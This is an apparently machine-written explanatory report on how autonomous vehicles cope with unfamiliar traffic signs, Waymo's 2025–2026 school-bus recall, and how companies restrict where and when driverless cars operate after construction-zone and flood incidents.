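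A third approach is to compare several models. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on the same images and used the spread of their probabilities for "stop sign" as a measure of doubt. They were studying fog, low sun and blocked views, but the same measure could flag unfamiliar signs. However, all five detectors had learned from the same dataset, and models can agree on the same wrong label when a sign is missing from all their training data.

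The designers then choose a cut-off. Under the rule in *Open Horizons* (2025), the system gives the best-matching known label if the score is at or below the cut-off and answers "unknown" if it is above. A lower cut-off catches more unfamiliar signs but rejects more familiar ones. Finally, the car must respond to an "unknown" answer, but most of the research does not cover how.

Two measures of how well a detector spots unfamiliar images are common. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect detector 100%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) explains the other measure, FPR95, as the probability that an unfamiliar image passes as familiar when the cut-off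 lets 95% of familiar images pass. A lower FPR95 is better.

### Experiments with unfamiliar signs

Detectors of unfamiliar images do very well on an easy test. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) trained classifiers on 35,000 images of 43 types of German sign, then mixed in photographs of scenes, nature and objects, and random noise. The simplest method, based on the highest softmax probability, had an AUROC of 99.0% and let through 3.0% of the unfamiliar images at the standard cut-off, compared with 0.13% for their best system.

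That system also checks each answer against what people know about signs. Separate networks identify the colour and shape, and a label of "stop" raises the unfamiliarity score unless the sign is red and octagonal. An engineer can then see which rule a suspicious image broke. But none of the unfamiliar images came from a collection of traffic signs, and telling a road sign from a forest is much easier than telling a new road sign from a familiar one. A new sign in a standard colour and shape might break no rule. For example, if a classifier has learned speed limits of 20 and 50 but not 30, it might mistake a 30 for a 20, and the sign would still have the right colour and shape for a 20.

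*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares established detectors on several sets of unfamiliar images, using general photographs. The softmax method failed to flag 43% of the images in a set of nature photographs, but 74% in a set chosen to resemble the known classes. Nine other established methods missed 74% to 92% of that second set.

Ruiz and Serrat tested a system on unfamiliar signs by keeping some of the rarest sign types out of its training data. They used two large sign collections, one from China and one from around the world. The system arranges the known signs in a tree, with individual speed limits under "speed limit", for example. It tries to place a new sign under the right branch rather than just label it "unknown". If it succeeds, a car whose training data had no 30 limit would at least recognize that sign as a speed limit.

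With the cut-off set so that the system named 90% of known signs correctly, it placed 75% of the new Chinese signs under the right branch, but only 24% of the new signs in the worldwide collection. Allowing accuracy on known signs to fall to 80% raised these figures only to 81% and 36%.

The gap between the collections probably comes from their contents. The Chinese one contains only standard circles and triangles, whose appearance indicates much of their meaning. The worldwide one also has direction, information and highway signs, and one label can cover several national designs. The 24% is a harsh measure of how well the system recognises new signs, because a new sign placed under the wrong branch counts as a failure even though the system recognised it as new. But the test is lenient in tolerating errors on one known sign in ten, which would be far too many on the road.

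Signs from another country are usually an easier problem. When Zhao and colleagues held back a dataset and its region, CLIP averaged 93.5%. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, averaged 89.0% and varied more by region, scoring 95.1% on Belgian signs, 90.7% on American ones and 84.6% on Polish ones. CLIP scored 97.2% on the Polish signs, so accuracy can depend more on the model than on the country.

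These figures provide little evidence about signs with no counterpart in the training data. The researchers matched the labels of all the datasets to one shared list and merged signs with the same meaning. A Polish "no entry" sign therefore counts as the same class as a German one, and the training data contains many German ones. The test mostly measures whether a model recognises a familiar kind of sign in a foreign design.

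In the same study, ResNet50 correctly classified 83.8% of images from classes with fewer than 40 test images. Given the ratio of training to test data, each of these classes had fewer than about 180 training images, including artificially modified copies. The danger is greater before developers know about a new sign, because once they do, they may not need many pictures of it to reach moderate accuracy.

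### Can a model that reads work it out?

Vision-language models might avoid this period, since they have learned from varied text and pictures and could recognise a sign without training on signs. Zhao and colleagues tested three such models, untrained on signs, on their list of 454 sign classes. Given only the class names, CLIP identified 6.6% of signs correctly, LLaVA 10.6% and BLIP 14.3%. Adding descriptions of each sign's setting and the rule behind it raised the scores to 9.7%, 17.2% and 17.5%. Guessing would give about 0.2%, so the models did much better than chance but were still far too inaccurate for driving. After training on the dataset, all three scored above 94%.

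The models in that test date from 2021 to 2023. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested newer ones on complex signs, also without training them on signs. The best, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0% of the signs correctly, which the paper calls "falling far short of practical deployment needs". It did better on lane signs (74.8%) than on direction signs (55.9%). A smaller model, more likely to fit in a car, described 48.3% correctly. The two studies set different tasks, so the difference between 17.5% and 68.0% doesn't measure progress. Models released since may do better.

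Zhu and Sidhu (2025), in *SignRAG*, propose identifying signs by looking them up in a database of official designs. A vision-language model first describes the sign in words. The system uses the description to find the most similar designs, and a language model then chooses among them. An engineer can add a new sign by putting its official drawing in the database, without collecting photographs or retraining the model. That would suit a sign that a government announces in advance, but it would help less with a handwritten board at a flooded road, because the database wouldn't contain it.

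### Unfamiliar signs on video

Combining frames can correct a bad first guess or make it permanent. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes an Indian system whose classifier covers 41 types of sign and can answer "unknown". In night-time video with unfamiliar signs, the system correctly answered "unknown", with 91% confidence, for a direction board whose format was missing from its training data. It also labelled a large decorative board "direction" with 89% confidence. These are single frames and give no error rate, but confidence alone would not have separated the right answer from the wrong one.

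The system keeps the last five classifications of each sign. It locks a label once at least three of the five agree and their average confidence exceeds 60%. After that, it ignores "unknown" results and changes the label only if another known label appears at least three times with an average confidence more than five points higher. If it had locked "direction" at an average of 89%, only a different known label averaging more than 94% could have replaced it. The lock is meant to stop a few blurred frames from erasing a correct reading. It does harm when a sign was not in the training data, because the correct answer is then "unknown", which the system ignores once a label is locked.

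Video also lowers accuracy in general. Three research systems lost 20 to 30 percentage points of average precision when tested on every frame of the original recordings instead of selected still images. Ruiz and Serrat, and Zhao and colleagues, used cropped stills in their experiments on new signs, so a moving car may do worse than their results.

### Five hundred false alarms for each true one

Unfamiliar signs are rare where developers have collected data, so even a good detector is hard to use. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar signs but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 signs, it will flag on average 0.95 unfamiliar signs and 500 familiar ones, or about 526 false alarms for each true one. At one sign per mile, the car would raise a false alarm about every 20 miles and a true one about every 10,500 miles.

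In general,

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − u) × f / (u × d)

where u is the share of signs that are unfamiliar, f is the share of familiar signs that the detector flags, and d is the share of unfamiliar signs that it catches.

The usual measures do not show how many alarms would be false when unfamiliar signs are rare. FPR95 fixes the false alarm rate on familiar inputs at 5%, so a better score means only that the system catches more of the unfamiliar ones. At that cut-off, Kirchheim and Ortmeier's best system catches 99.87% of unfamiliar images, but if one sign in 10,000 were unfamiliar, it would still raise about 500 false alarms for each true one. Another measure, detection error, assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common. For cases where unfamiliar inputs are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are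 true. This helps only if the test set has roughly the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs as the road.

With d still at 95%, false alarms would fall to one per true alarm only if the detector flagged about one familiar sign in 10,500. If the car waited for three flags in a row before raising an alarm, and the three looks were independent, f would fall to 0.0125% and d to 86%, leaving about 1.5 false alarms per true one. But the looks aren't independent, because a faded or bent sign looks odd in every frame and the detector will probably flag it every time.

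A map could help more. If someone has already identified a permanent sign and put it on the map, the car can ignore an alarm about that sign as long as it is still in its mapped location. Alarms would then matter only for signs that aren't on the map, and unfamiliar signs should be more common among those. If one unmapped sign in 100 is unfamiliar, the same detector raises about five false alarms per true one.

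Some objects flagged as unknown signs are not signs. In the Indian system's rain video, the detector drew a box around a car's brake light, blurred by drops on the lens, and the classifier labeled it "unknown" with 83% confidence. It was correct not to assign the light to a known sign class, but a car that stopped for every unknown sign would have stopped for it.

### What a car can do about an unknown sign

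Whether 500 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the car does after each one. A driver-assistance system can simply leave the display blank and let the driver read the sign. A driverless car has to act, and each of its options has a drawback.

Slowing down is the cheapest and buys the most time. Vassilev and colleagues estimate the distance a car needs to stop as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

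where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f here is the friction of the road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Slowing to 20 mph reduces the wet distance to about 26 metres. In a town, doing this every 20 miles would be a minor nuisance. On a motorway, sudden slowing could cause a rear-end collision.

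Stopping for an unfamiliar sign is the safest response if the sign means the road is closed, but the most dangerous if the sign is irrelevant and traffic is fast. It makes sense only when the car has a safe place to stop or other evidence of danger, such as cones or a barrier.

The car can ask a human through remote assistance, but an answer takes time. At 30 mph a car covers 134 metres in ten seconds, so if it flags the sign from 100 metres away and keeps its speed, a ten-second answer arrives 34 metres after it has passed the sign. Asking therefore works only if the car also slows or stops. The human may have a poor picture and can be wrong, as in the school-bus case described in the next section. With hundreds of false alarms for each true one, the staff would also spend nearly all their time confirming ordinary signs, and people stop paying attention when they do that kind of work.

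An autonomous vehicle that doesn't recognize a sign can follow other drivers who understand it. If every car ahead leaves the road at the same exit, the road beyond is probably closed. This doesn't work when the road is empty, when other drivers are breaking the rule, when the rule applies only to some vehicles, or when the cars ahead run the same software.

A partial reading would make these choices easier. If the car could tell that an unknown sign belonged to the "prohibition" branch, it could slow down and prepare to stop, and if the sign was for tourists, it could carry on. How much a false alarm disrupted the drive would then depend on the branch, and most might not disrupt it at all. This is the best argument for Ruiz and Serrat's approach, but a system that finds the right branch for only 24% of new signs can't support such a policy.

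However the car responds to an unfamiliar sign, it can send a picture of it to the developers. If the sign is permanent, a person can identify it and add it to the fleet's map, but this only helps cars that reach the sign later.

Vassilev and colleagues write that human drivers can cope with conditions they have never met, while AI models are far less able to. The only known remedy is to train on data that represent every possible road condition, and they doubt that anyone can collect it all. If they are right, developers can reduce the number of unseen signs but can't eliminate them, so the safety case has to cover how the vehicle responds to an unknown sign.

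### Altered signs and unseen signs compared

Suppose tests show that a car rarely misreads altered signs but often fails on signs that were not in its training data. We can compare the two kinds of failure with the formula from the first section, N × p × h. The figures below are illustrative, and no study has measured them on a fleet.

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles and meets one altered sign per million miles and one unfamiliar sign per 10,000 miles. It misreads 5% of the altered signs, which is close to the average success rate of the attacks in the car-park tests, and misses half of the unfamiliar ones. On average, the fleet would make 0.1 errors on altered signs and 100 on unfamiliar signs.

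With these numbers, a perfect defence against stickers would prevent one error every 20 million miles, while halving the miss rate for unseen signs would prevent 500 over the same distance. Doing well on altered signs would therefore make almost no difference to whether the fleet reads signs well enough, and developers would do better to work on unseen signs.

The ranking depends on the assumptions, and some plausible changes would reverse it.

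| Assumption | Errors from altered signs | Errors from unseen signs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2 × 5% = 0.1 | 200 × 50% = 100 |
| One unseen sign per million miles, in a well-mapped city | 2 × 5% = 0.1 | 2 × 50% = 1 |
| Coordinated attack on ten stop signs | 1,400 × 100% = 1,400 | 200 × 50% = 100 |

In the attack, someone alters ten stop signs, each of which the fleet passes 20 times a day, and nobody notices for a week. The pattern works every time, as two patterns did on one of the production cars. A map that already contained the stop signs would prevent many of these errors.

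The table counts errors, and the two causes could rank differently by harm. Many unfamiliar signs may concern parking, tourist sights or other types of vehicle, and missing those hurts nobody, whereas an attacker would choose a sign that matters. With the starting figures, the two causes do equal harm if an error on an altered sign is 1,000 times as likely to lead to a collision as an error on an unseen one. The difference could be that large if nearly all the unseen signs were trivial. But if even one in 100 were as important as a stop sign, the fleet would make ten serious errors on unseen signs for every one on an altered sign. Signs that close a road or a ramp are uncommon and important, and a later section covers cases where cars missed them.

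The 100 errors may also be less varied than they seem. A report from the first car could prevent most of them if all 200 encounters involve one new sign on a busy street, but it would help little if they involve 200 different signs. Developers could find out which by recording every sign that their software flagged or that a human later found it had missed, along with what the sign meant. The record would also show how often a fleet meets signs that were not in the training data and how many of those signs matter, which are two of the numbers the comparison lacks.

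## Waymo's recall over stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the bus driver turns the signals off. Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin at least 30 times between May 2025 and January 2026, although the signs were unaltered and are among the most familiar on the road.

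### The reports, the update and the recall

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and back along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

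Atlanta's public schools reported six incidents of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin Independent School District, which has cameras on all its buses, had counted 19 by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year.

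On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix before its next scheduled software release. It installed the update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Austin ISD's lawyers complained in a letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured them that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. Some of the cars in these five violations may still have had the old software, since the installation took until 17 November.

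In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, then asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 cars, on 10 December. The recall changed nothing on the road because its remedy, according to Waymo's filing, was the update that the cars already had. Phil Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, nevertheless counts the update and the recall as two failed fixes. Waymo may have attempted an earlier fix, since it told reporters in October that it had issued updates, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*.

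The violations continued, reaching 24 in Austin by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025. Its public summary doesn't give the total.

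The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The recall covered all 3,067 driverless-capable cars that had run the faulty software on Waymo's fifth-generation system. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has publicly explained the difference of 172. The simplest explanation is that Waymo retired some of the cars in the eleven months between the two counts, but this is a guess.

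### Recognising the bus and driving on

Waymo says its cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses and then wrongly proceeded. The software is designed to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Sometimes a car that was yielding to a school bus calculated that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The feature already existed, but Waymo dates the fault to a release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the recall update, keeping out of the way no longer takes precedence over staying still for a bus with its signals on.

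This failure is one of the four errors described in the first section. The vehicle read the sign correctly but responded wrongly, so better recognition would not have prevented it.

Waymo's explanation doesn't fit every incident. Atlanta's reports begin in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed or stopped. When a car did stop and then go, it generally wasn't moving out of the bus's way. A bus loading children isn't about to leave, so a waiting car can't be holding it up.

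Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. A driver can go after stopping and checking at a roadside stop sign, but has to stay stopped for the sign on a school bus. His comparison suggests another possible cause, which is that the software may recognise the bus's sign but apply the roadside rule. That would again be a wrong response to a correctly read sign.

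The cars that never slowed are harder to classify, because a video taken from the bus can't show whether their software missed the lights and the stop arm or detected both and planned badly. Waymo's own records should show which. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users in each incident, an explanation of the decision, and a description of how the cars detect and classify stopped buses. Waymo seems to have thought that recognition needed work too. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the company collected data on Austin's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals.

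### The morning of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot order a recall, is also investigating the Austin incidents. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one that happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the update.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

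The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past the bus in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The recall addressed a fault in which the software classified the car as blocking a school bus, but nothing in the preliminary report suggests that this happened here. The car stopped correctly, sent a question to an agent and acted on the agent's wrong answer, so the recall remedy could have worked that morning without preventing the violation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No".

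Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The agent in Michigan did not steer or brake. The agent answered a question, and the software did the driving. As a backstop for perception, this arrangement helps only when the software registers doubt. If it is confidently wrong, it sends no question. For stopped buses with their signals on,

share of buses passed = c + a × w

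where c is the share of buses at which the software is confidently wrong and drives on, a is the share at which it asks for help, and w is the share of those questions to which the agent wrongly answers "No". Suppose that out of 10,000 buses the software is confidently wrong at five and asks about 500, and that agents get 1% of the answers wrong. The cars then pass ten buses. Perfect agents would prevent only five of those violations.

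How the car uses the agent's answer may matter more than the agent's skill. A wrong "no" sent the empty car past a bus that was picking up children, while a wrong "yes" would only have made it wait briefly. Because a wrong "no" is so much more dangerous, the car could wait for the bus to leave whenever it suspects a school bus, or require a second agent to confirm a "no". If two agents each made mistakes 1% of the time, independently, both would be wrong once in 10,000 questions. In practice, both would be wrong more often than that, because they would be looking at the same picture.

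The previous section listed copying the other traffic as one option for a car that meets an unknown sign. That would also have failed here, because four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent answered.

### The dispute over a halt

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a district police officer named Pickford says Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and declined". The district repeated its request in January.

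KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as claiming that the November updates had raised performance around buses "to a level better than human drivers". The figures from Austin for that autumn are evidence against this claim.

Koopman estimates that about 1% of human drivers in Austin had passed a stopped bus, based on 7,000 violations and some 700,000 residents. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars, or 12%. These rates need to be adjusted for mileage and time period. Waymo's 2,000 to 3,000 cars drive two million miles a week, or between 650 and 1,000 miles each, while a private car covers perhaps 250, so a robotaxi drives roughly three to four times as far. The 7,000 violations also seem to be a full year's total, while Waymo's 24 took about half a school year. After both adjustments,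 Waymo's cars passed stopped buses about six to eight times as often per mile as human drivers did. The estimate is rough, because nobody has published how many stopped buses either group met.

Most of those 24 violations came before the update, so only the later ones can test Waymo's claim about the updated software. The district reported five more between 20 November and mid-January, when schools were open for about five weeks. If the update had changed nothing, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time. At the average human rate, on the same rough figures, there would have been about one. Waymo's claim therefore had little public support when Peña made it.

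Waymo also stresses that no collisions occurred, and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses. This is an argument about h, the chance that an error leads to harm. The incidents are weak evidence about h, because by the calculation in the first section, 30 passes without a collision are compatible with a chance of up to about 10% per pass. Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is better evidence, but it averages over all kinds of driving, little of which involves children stepping off a bus.

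A reader replying to Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether it is worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. But Waymo didn't have to choose between overall safety and safety around school buses. Koopman suggests that it could have avoided scheduled bus stops or put safety drivers in the cars, and he notes that Austin ISD has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. If the cars are safer than the human drivers who would have replaced them, halting service completely for eight hours a day would have made the roads less safe, and avoiding the buses would have sacrificed much less of that benefit.

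The district was also troubled that the offences kept recurring. About 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, but Pickford told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a ticket corrects only one human driver, whereas a working update corrects every car at once. Until an update works, though, every car with the same software can repeat the offence.

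### What would show that the fix works

In November 2026 Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. In Austin, this could be strong evidence that its cars commit fewer violations than the average human driver. At the average human rate, on the rough figures above, Waymo's 200 cars there would commit six to eight violations in a 36-week school year, or about one every five weeks. By the rule of three, about 15 school weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is lower than that. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November. If the cameras on all 519 buses were working, the district cited every violation they recorded, and Waymo drove in Austin as much as before, then its claim to do better than the average human driver now has the support it lacked in December 2025.

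An absence of citations is much weaker evidence where buses have no cameras, because someone has to see the violation and report it. If a share s of violations leads to a citation, a period without citations is compatible with up to about 3/s violations, or about 30 if one in ten is cited.

Waymo's statement is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's. If the incidents stopped in March, more were reported in the four months after the update than in the whole period before it, and the update achieved little. If they didn't stop, cars have been passing buses without receiving citations. Closer attention after the recall and a larger fleet may each explain part of the increase. The rate could also have halved and most incidents would still have come after the update, because the period since then contains almost three times as many school weeks as the autumn before it. The dates of the incidents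 would resolve much of this, but NHTSA's summary doesn't include them.

It is unclear how many stopped school buses the cars meet. Peña said in January that they handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). If that means 3,000 stopped buses with their signals on, one week without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 1,000, and a school year without a failure lowers it to one in 36,000. If it includes every bus that drives by in traffic, the bounds are much weaker. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the count needed to calculate these bounds.

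Waymo can count failures better than the police can. It found the earliest case in its recall filing through its own monitoring. The car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, and no citation was issued. A count of failures per stopped bus, taken from the cars' records and checked by someone outside the company, would be far better evidence than citations.

Staged tests are a poor substitute for driving in traffic. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. If a car fails at one stopped bus in 1,000, 50 staged encounters have only a 5% chance of producing a failure. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that may trigger the fault.

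Engineers can run the sensor data from recorded failures through the new software and check whether the car now stays stopped. This tests a fix in the circumstances where the old software failed, but only against known causes. Replaying the September incidents could not have revealed that an agent in Michigan would give a wrong answer in January.

A good result may not carry over to the next release either. Koopman points out that if the failures were new that autumn, the millions of miles driven before then did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

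### What a recognition test would have missed

Suppose a regulator had required only that the cars recognise school buses and stop arms with a certain accuracy. If Waymo's explanation is right, the software could have scored the same before and after the August release, and only the later version would have driven on. The total share of stopped buses that a car passes is

m + (1 − m) × r

where m is the share that it fails to recognise, assuming that it drives past all of those, and r is the share of recognised buses that it passes anyway. If m is one in 10,000 and r is one in 1,000, the car passes about 11 buses in 10,000. Perfect recognition would still leave ten.

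A more useful test would record whether the car stayed stopped until the bus's signals turned off, and would count any failure regardless of its cause. It would have to include the remote agents, since the car acts on their answers. The same approach suits any sign whose meaning depends on who or what is carrying it, such as a crossing guard's stop sign, another example Koopman gives. Recognition scores would still help engineers find the cause of a failure, because a car that misses a stop arm needs a different repair from one that detects it and drives on.

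## Restricting where and when the cars drive

A company whose cars can't yet handle a situation can keep them away from it. Waymo did this in the spring of 2026, after several cars had driven into freeway construction zones and one into a flood. It could impose a restriction within a day, while new software took weeks. By November, though, its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again, and others had stopped in flooded streets in San Francisco.

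### Closed ramps and lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

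On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, but doesn't say how many cars each cause affected. If a car recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, the error was in its response rather than its perception, as may also have been the case for the cars that passed school buses.

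Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars, all those able to drive on freeways without a human. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It reached the whole fleet between 16 and 29 June. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Passengers in Phoenix could ride on freeways from 29 July, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow within days.

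The problem had not shown up in crash records. At the time of the recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near freeways around Phoenix, none of them in a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. A car that drives through a closure without hitting anything doesn't appear in such data.

The cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises Waymo's next filing, gives eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The software update didn't end the problem, but it may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period. Nobody outside the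 company can tell without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It cited three cars that had entered an active closure on US 101 and one that had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. It also filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway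 lanes, manual traffic control*).

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater swept it into a creek. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

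The car's perception had therefore worked at least in part. Waymo doesn't explain why the car kept going. It may have done so because cameras and lidar can detect the surface of water more easily than its depth, and stopping abruptly for every large puddle on a fast road would risk a rear-end collision.

Waymo imposed new limits that day and decided on a recall four days later. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars from driving in more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended report describing it. No final remedy appears to be public.

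The interim limits failed in Atlanta within about a month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that a car drove into a flooded road there before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alerts, which Waymo relies on to plan for floods. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, Houston, Dallas and Austin. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

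*Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reports that at least five Waymo cars stopped in flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November, when the city centre had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m. and restored it the next day. It paused service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time because of the forecast, and gave no restart date, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). At that point Waymo's cars were still running on city streets elsewhere, including in Austin, but they drove on freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel.

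### How an operating domain is written and enforced

An operating domain may have a legal outer boundary. In California, the DMV approves the domain in which a company may deploy its cars, and it approved a larger one for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Until then, the permit had covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The company can offer service in a smaller area than the permit allows and narrow it further from hour to hour. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo changed its own approved scope of operation without needing a new permit.

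Engineers have to turn the written limits into conditions that software can check. A car may use a stretch of road only if every condition holds: the road is inside the mapped area, its class and speed limit are allowed, the hour and weather are acceptable, and nobody has reported a closure. The conditions can also depend on each other. Waymo's flood limits exclude higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding is raised, so whether a road is open may change from day to day.

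| Limit | How the system checks it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped area, type of road | The car's position on the map | The map is out of date |
| Time of day | A clock | The trip overruns |
| Speed | The mapped speed limit and the car's own speed | A temporary limit is missing from the map |
| Weather | Forecasts, official alerts, the car's sensors | Local conditions change before an alert |
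| Planned closure | The road authority's schedule | The crew starts early or moves the cones |
| Flood, crash scene, police control | The car's sensors, or a report from someone else | Nobody has noticed or reported it yet |

Most of the enforcement happens before a trip starts. If engineers have marked all freeways as unavailable in the map, the routing software won't plan a route that includes one. The service can also refuse a ride that would end after permitted hours. When Waymo resumed freeway trips in July, it warned riders that it might route them another way "for reasons known ahead of time", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

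During the trip, the system has to keep checking that the car is within its limits, because the road or the weather may change. The car can also receive a new limit by radio. For example, California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary and require it to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

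### Limits that depend on perception

A car banned from all freeways doesn't need to recognise ramp-closure signs, because it never reaches a ramp. If the ban covers only closed freeways, the car has to know which ones are closed. If it finds out by reading the signs, the ban relies on the car's ability to recognise them, which is the weakness the ban was meant to address.

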